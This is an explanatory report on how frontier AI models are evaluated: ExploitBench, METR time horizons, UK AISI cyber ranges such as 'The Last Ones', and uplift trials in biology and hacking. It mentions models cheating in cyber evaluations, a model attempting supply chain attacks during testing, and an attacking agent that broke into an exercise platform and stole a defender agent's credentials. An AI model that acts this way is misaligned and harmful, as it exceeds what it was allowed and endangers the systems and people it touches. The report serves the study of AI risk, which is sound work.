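CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how hard it can be to trace a change in a score. CAISI gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark.

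Neither document explains the difference. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second is equally precise, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25, so a change in the setup seems more likely, though not certain. The earlier report states that the model had 300 messages per task and a scaffold tuned to match the benchmark's official version. The later one gives neither a message limit nor a scaffold for ExploitBench, so readers cannot check whether either changed.

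A difference of 2.6 points matters little when judging GLM-5.2 alone, but it could distort a comparison with another model. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the later assessment, which is 8 points above GLM-5.2's score in that assessment and 10.6 points above GLM-5.2's score in the earlier report.

### Time horizons

A percentage score on a benchmark is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the tasks. METR instead measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

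To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It chooses a scaffold using a separate small set of tasks and then runs the model on the main set. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

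where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, a 33% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model can work unattended for eight hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do a professional's daily work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and the people METR times are new to each task, more like freelancers than staff who already know the project.

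Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, an eightfold increase in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

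Horizons have also become harder to measure, partly because METR ran short of long tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a suite, the results give little evidence of where its ability ends. Before the November update, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally.

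With so few long tasks, the details of the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need, which would make the horizons too high by that standard. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. It could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

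A steady doubling time may also give the false impression that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

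Judgement is harder still to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But experts have to read and score each answer, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

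Horizons also depend on the token budget. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI also found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. At that steeper rate, a horizon that had been doubling every five months would double about every three. Officials who use a horizon to estimate how long they have to prepare therefore need to know the token budget used to measure it.

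### DualChem, a test of dual-use knowledge

Time horizons mostly describe software work. Evaluators often test chemistry knowledge with questions instead. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI training data and tests, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them.

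DualChem's questions are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge could serve a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. They are more ambiguous than the requests in earlier benchmarks and closer to what a working chemist might ask. Those benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can often recognise by their wording. Scale keeps the data private so that the questions do not end up in models' training data.

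Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Such figures mean little without a human score for comparison. UK AISI reports that people with PhDs or similar experience scored only 48% on its own set of chemistry questions, so 50% can be an expert's result on a hard enough test. How graders treat refusals also matters, since counting them as wrong answers would understate the ability of a model that often refuses.

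Scale also found that models still answered most of the questions they recognised as possibly dual-use, which reflects their safeguards rather than their capability. A Scale researcher told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Questions can show that a model has the knowledge, but only a study with people can show whether a novice could use it.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

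If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be a poor prompt, a weak scaffold, a refusal or too few tokens. A capability score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do at their best, because it often cannot train them further, does not give them the largest possible budgets and does not always build a scaffold for the task.

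The bound can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. After a release, users build better scaffolds, and falling token prices let more people afford the long runs that solve the hardest tasks.

A score can overstate what a model can do if the model saw the answers in training or cheated, if the evaluators tuned their prompts on the test questions, or if the model was lucky in a small number of runs. The score is also a lower bound only for the tasks in the test. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole rather than using automatic checks, so a model that passes every automatic test may still produce code that a company would not use.

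When a decision depends on a threshold, high scores are therefore more conclusive than low ones. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In the previous section's example, the threshold was crossed if the agent broke into three of ten simulated networks. UK AISI's model could seem well below that threshold with the smaller budget and reach it with the larger one. So evaluators should fix the budget along with the threshold, and test at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising. They can stop when the score levels off, or when the runs cost more than the attacker in the threat model could pay.

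## Testing whole cyberattacks in simulated networks

The ten simulated company networks in the worked example are cyber ranges, networks built for practising or testing attacks. Evaluators use them to find out whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

### From puzzles to whole attacks

Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text. They are cheap to run and easy to grade, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they tend to be unrealistic and fairly simple, and that they rarely include the monitoring a real intruder would face. Each puzzle also tests a few skills in isolation, while an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines.

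In a long attack, a small difference in how reliably agents complete each step makes a large difference in how often they finish. If an attack has 32 steps, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²), while one that gets each right 99% of the time will finish about 72%. Puzzle scores of 95% and 99% alone would make the two agents look nearly equal. This calculation is only a rough model, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry one.

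Puzzles have also become too easy to separate the best models. Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the 80% time horizon on its narrow hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

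### ExploitBench

Exploit benchmarks test one part of an attack in more depth. Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as a success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the developers' fix. It then has 300 turns to write an exploit that works with V8's usual defences switched on.

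Software awards up to 16 flags for each flaw, in five tiers of increasing severity:

1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of the engine.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. It gains some control over memory inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a flaw.
4. It gains access to memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes control of the engine. The highest flag is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like.

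The grader changes its secret test values each round, and an exploit must work in all three rounds to earn a flag. A model therefore gets no credit for printing the answer it expects or copying a memory address from a published description of the flaw.

In May 2026 Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of three runs. A run cost about $204 on average. None of the eight publicly available models achieved it in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The choice of model made a far larger difference here than the scaffold, which had only a small effect.

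ExploitBench gives the model the fix, so the test resembles the period just after a software update, when attackers can study the fix and target people who have not installed it. It does not test whether the model can discover new flaws. A high score is a good reason to install updates faster, but Lee and Brumley warn against reading it as a success rate for real attacks. A real attacker would also have to write a useful payload, get it past security software and make it work on browser versions other than the one tested.

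The benchmark soon became too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September 2026, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company network with about 20 hosts (computers and servers) in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

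The agent starts inside the network but has no passwords or other credentials, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes. Its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the required skills, including exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The 32 steps form nine milestones. The agent has a standard set of hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. The scaffold condenses the record of work so far so that the agent can continue working.

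UK AISI usually gives a model ten attempts and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs. The average reflects partial progress, but it doesn't show why an agent stopped. The agent may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

When an agent fails early, the skills it would have needed later can also go untested. UK AISI built a second range, "Cooling Tower", to test attacks on the computers that control industrial equipment. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems and failed to complete it, so the test gave little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

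Evaluators have to check how an agent reached the end of a simulated attack before they count the run as a success, because the agent may have cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were out. They compared the model with GLM-5.2 and with the leading American models:

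| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the figures behind the assessment's charts.

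Kimi K3 completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. It completed all 32 steps in that attempt and roughly 170 across all ten, so the other nine averaged about 15. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench must include credit for partial progress, since the model never reached the highest flag. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote working attacks for a third of the flaws. The assessment doesn't define the score, but if all 16 flags count equally, a model that earned only the five flags for reaching and triggering each flaw would score 31%.

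As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The American safeguards would have blocked at least some requests, so an attacker choosing between the public versions would have faced a smaller gap than the table suggests.

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, which made the result more important.

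### Why a model can fail one test and complete the other

A model could break through a whole company network despite producing no severe exploits in 41 tries because the two tests require different skills. The 41 failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Lee and Brumley point out that network attacks involve configuration and movement between machines, while their benchmark is about corrupting a program's memory. An intruder who finds an administrator's password can log in without needing to break a browser.

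The targets also differ in difficulty. V8 runs on billions of devices, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. "The Last Ones", by contrast, contains a deliberate chain of weaknesses leading to the goal, so an agent that gets stuck has missed something. A real network may have no route from the intruder's starting point to the goal, or it may have several that nobody planned.

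The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's poor exploit results. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught Kimi K3 little about exploits. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because seven of the eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested, including three from Anthropic, never achieved arbitrary code execution in any setup.

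### Harder ranges and active defenders

UK AISI says that "The Last Ones" lacks three things an intruder would often face in a real company: people actively defending the network, defensive software, and any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Ghanem had described defensive tools as part of the institute's approach to ranges in early 2025, but this range has none. UK AISI therefore said in April 2026 that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

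Models soon got better at the undefended ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Both versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so comparing their scores requires knowing which version the testers used.

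UK AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. In December it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran without their cyber safeguards.

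This is much stronger evidence than a completed run of "The Last Ones" because the models had to find weaknesses the designers had not planted. The objection that the range contains an intentional path therefore no longer applies. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The success rate covers only completed runs, so it could be lower if it included runs that ended early. Stronger controls, such as restricted accounts, make an intruder's work harder, but an active defender who notices the intruder can also disconnect a machine or change the passwords. A company with a security team would therefore need results from a range where someone responds to the attack.

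Some ranges do include an opponent. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes exercises in which an AI defender works against an attacking agent. In one, the attacker found its routes blocked and tried to break into the platform hosting the exercise. In an environment that both agents shared, it read the defender's instructions and stole its administrator credentials.

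Alias Robotics concludes that static ranges severely underestimate real-world risk. UK AISI's reasoning suggests that they overestimate the risk to well-defended companies, because a network without defenders is easier to attack. Both could be partly right, because a defender makes an attack harder but an AI defender can itself be attacked. Alias Robotics' examples do not settle the question, because both attacks exploited how the exercise was set up and would matter to a real company only if it left its AI defender exposed in the same way.

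Defenders also make results from a range harder to compare. If a detection product updates itself between two tests, or a human team learns from the first attack, the model tested second faces a harder test. Evaluators could keep a fixed version of the range to track trends and use a live one to study how well defences work.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates from two comparisons that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the range "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the second comparison as weaker evidence.

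The results for DeepSeek V4-Pro show how much the gap depends on the test. On the narrow tasks, it was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

Kimi K3's result on the range fits UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap fairly well. It reached step 17 on average, while Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, reached step 16. But on ExploitBench, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had come close by July to Mythos Preview's results from the spring. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Officials who plan defences around that gap are therefore assuming that the most dangerous skills spread as fast as ordinary ones.

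The estimate could also be too long, because UK AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by retrying a few times.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, but they make a low success rate less reassuring for a cheap model.

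### From the range to a real network

UK AISI says Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI say the same of Kimi K3. The results for "The Last Ones" support this claim, but not an estimate of how many real companies such a model could break into, because nobody has shown how closely the range resembles a typical company's network.

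The unskilled intruder with $500 in the earlier example first had to find a way into the network, and "The Last Ones" begins after this step. A model could complete the range every time and still be little use to someone who cannot get in. To test the whole threat model, evaluators would need a range that starts outside the network, or a separate test of how well the model helps people get in.

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts also doesn't show that the model is safe, because the intruder could run it repeatedly. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The true rate is uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. At GLM-5.2's estimated price per run, ten attempts would cost $460, which is within the intruder's budget.

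Repeated attempts on one real company would probably not be independent, because a failed attack could alert the staff. An attacker targeting that company may therefore get only one or two good chances. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try ten companies once each, and can expect to get into one of them if their networks are as weakly defended as the range.

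## Measuring how much a model helps a person

A cyber range tests what an agent can do by itself, but in many threat models a person does most of the work and asks a model for advice. To measure how much the advice helps, researchers run an uplift study. They randomly assign people to two groups, one with a model and the other with ordinary tools such as a search engine, then give both groups the same task and compare the results.

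Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more motivated. If the groups are large enough, these differences will be spread about evenly between them, so any gap in the results probably comes from the model.

Researchers report the gap in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 17% with it. The increase is 12 percentage points, and the success rate is 3.4 times as high. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise from 5/95 to 17/83, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.9.

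### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, such as accurate pipetting and growing cells, which together stood in for more dangerous work with viruses. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

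Both groups could use the internet. The 77 participants in one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. For the other 76, the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and network. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the graders did not know which group each sample came from.

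The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But that comparison excludes everyone who quit, and if having a model affected who quit, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

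People with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given their statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. But the evidence is fairly weak, because they turned to this analysis only after so few people had finished.

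### Why a small trial can miss real uplift

The chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size is called its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

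where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Smaller effects need far larger groups:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
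| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much bigger effect, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than their pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested. Only 6.6% of the comparison group completed them, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

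"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and the confidence interval shows which other effects they are compatible with. In this trial, models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it to about 17%. An official worried about a rise from 5% to 10% therefore learns almost nothing from the main result, but one who feared a rise to 40% can be fairly reassured, at least about novices using mid-2025 models.

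A larger trial would also have given a clear result in the earlier worked example, which had 100 people per group. With 430 people per group and the same success rates of 9% and 4%, the interval for the increase would run from about 2 to 8 percentage points. That would show an increase, but one below the ten-point threshold.

Few organisations can put 860 people through eight weeks of laboratory work. Scoring how many steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information per person than recording only success or failure, so evaluators can use fewer people. But partial progress is a less direct measure of the harm they want to predict, because someone who completes nine steps out of ten may still be unable to hurt anyone.

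### Choices that raise or lower the measured effect

Uplift studies do not yet have a settled method. NIST's draft guidance on them (SP 2400-801) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so its recommendations may change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework from established experimental fields. The framework's four principles cover whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the right ability and whether the result applies to other people and settings. The paper adds a fifth principle, which covers transparency and whether others can repeat the study.

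The choice of participants strongly affects the result. A complete beginner may be unable to use good advice and an expert may not need it, so a study of either could find little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people planned attacks on paper. The study set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for this reason. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. These limits select the people with the most room to improve, so the measured effect is probably larger than it would be for the general public.

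Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Most trials allow a search engine and ban AI, so they measure the combined effect of all recent progress in language models rather than what one more model would add. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology planning trial that compared the company's Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3. Comparing two models will usually show a smaller effect than comparing a model with a search engine. It also let Reflection hide from participants which model they had. In most uplift studies, people know whether they are using AI, and this may make them try harder or give up sooner. Reflection's trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

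If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the measured effect shrinks. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 admitted using it occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

Safeguards can also make the effect smaller. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial run at the research institute RAND for UK AISI. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A trial with safeguards on estimates how much the public version helps, while one with safeguards off better estimates the help an attacker could get from an open-weight model or after a successful jailbreak.

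Training tends to increase how much a model helps people, since those who know how to question it should get more out of it. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of general training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. But practice alone may not be enough, because the participants who used the models most were not significantly better at growing cells.

A longer trial can widen or narrow the measured gap, because it gives people with a model time to work through the model's mistakes but also gives the comparison group time to catch up. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, so a shorter trial might have found a larger gap on that task.

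The researchers also need a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. A stand-in always leaves something out, and what it leaves out determines whether the result overstates or understates the model's help. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial could not detect any help that models give with setting one up or obtaining materials. If models give no such help and these are the hardest steps, the trial makes them look more useful than they would be to a real attacker. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so experts had to estimate how likely each was to work.

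Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure improved significantly and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. This strict rule reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. The revision test, however, could overstate uplift. Participants planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, and no group revised without it, so some of the improvement could have come from the second day's work.

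Researchers should define success before they see the results. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended, because the materials they provided made the original threshold unrealistic. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

### Why written tests and trials disagree

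Models do very well on biology tests. One outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that agents do on a computer, leading models matched or exceeded experts, although some tasks had few human experts for comparison. The laboratory trial did not find the large gain in novices' abilities that these results alone would suggest.

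Part of the explanation seems to be manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with no laboratory work and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with models answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

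The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. Only 47 of the participants were randomly assigned to a condition, while the other ten switched between working with and without models in a fixed order. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, and an effect this large is hard to attribute to the design.

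On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without AI. This shows that novices can get a lot of useful knowledge out of a model when the answer can be typed. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the scores don't show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist.

Novices did not get all the help that models could give, however. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using models scored 42.2%. Models alone did better on most of the benchmarks, which suggests that the novices often ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. People with models also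 had trouble spotting bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and people with models were about as likely to order the right ones as people without.

The laboratory work also required skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people who didn't became more convinced that a model would have helped.

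Manual skill can't be the whole explanation, though. The Amazon study needed no laboratory work either, and Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biology, even though experts rated 19% of the model's instruction there as expert-level or better. A benchmark question usually has one answer, but a full plan requires sound judgement about many connected steps. Amazon's strict definition of uplift may also have hidden a smaller effect. Of the four kinds of weapon in the study, it found uplift by that definition only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

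A benchmark score therefore tends to overstate what a novice could do with a model in a laboratory today. That may change if machines take over the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully assembled DNA. Where such robots are available, a model's score could become a better guide to what its users can achieve.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

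Most uplift studies recruit novices, because novices far outnumber experts and a lack of skill has long been one of the main barriers to making weapons. The hacking trial partly supports this choice. Aguirre and colleagues had 157 people attempt three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the first questions, perhaps because AI gave them enough basic skill and confidence to keep going. But most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so we can learn little about uplift from them.

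*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits with the laboratory trial, in which novices had trouble with wrong advice. The trial found no sign that earlier experience in biology changed the models' effect, but it was very unlikely to detect such a difference because nearly all the participants were beginners.

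Both could be right, since novices may gain most on easy tasks and trained people on hard ones. The risk also depends on how many people are in each group and how likely they are to succeed without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices would attempt an attack and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds one expected success. If 20 trained people would also attempt it and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%, that adds two more. In this example, a study of novices alone would miss two of the three expected successes that the model adds.

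### How quickly a trial goes out of date

It takes months to recruit people, run a trial and analyse the results. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended. The available models changed during the trial, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models the participants used are now several generations old.

The hacking trial's finding of limited uplift went out of date even faster, before RAND published it on 28 May. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the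 original trial had eight hours, and most failed at the harder challenges even with a chatbot's help.

The retest also has weaknesses. In at least one case, a model had an easier task because it used progress that another model had left on the target. The challenges had no defenders. The retest also did not measure uplift directly, because it had no human participants. Still, as in the worked example, if an agent can complete an attack from a plain instruction, a test with people is largely unnecessary. Biology still needs tests with people for as long as a person has to do the laboratory work.

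*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, describes standard libraries of tasks as one emerging solution. With a library, researchers would not have to design and pilot new tasks for every trial. They could also test each new model on the tasks on release, and run another trial with people when scores jump. If they reused the results of an old comparison group to save money, however, they could mistake changes in people's skills or in the tools available online for the effect of the model.

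## Testing how well a model withstands attack and misuse

Cyber ranges and uplift studies measure how much harm someone could do with a model's help. But a malicious user first has to get that help from the public version, and an outsider has to turn someone else's agent against its user, so testers need a different test for each kind of attack.

### Outsiders and users

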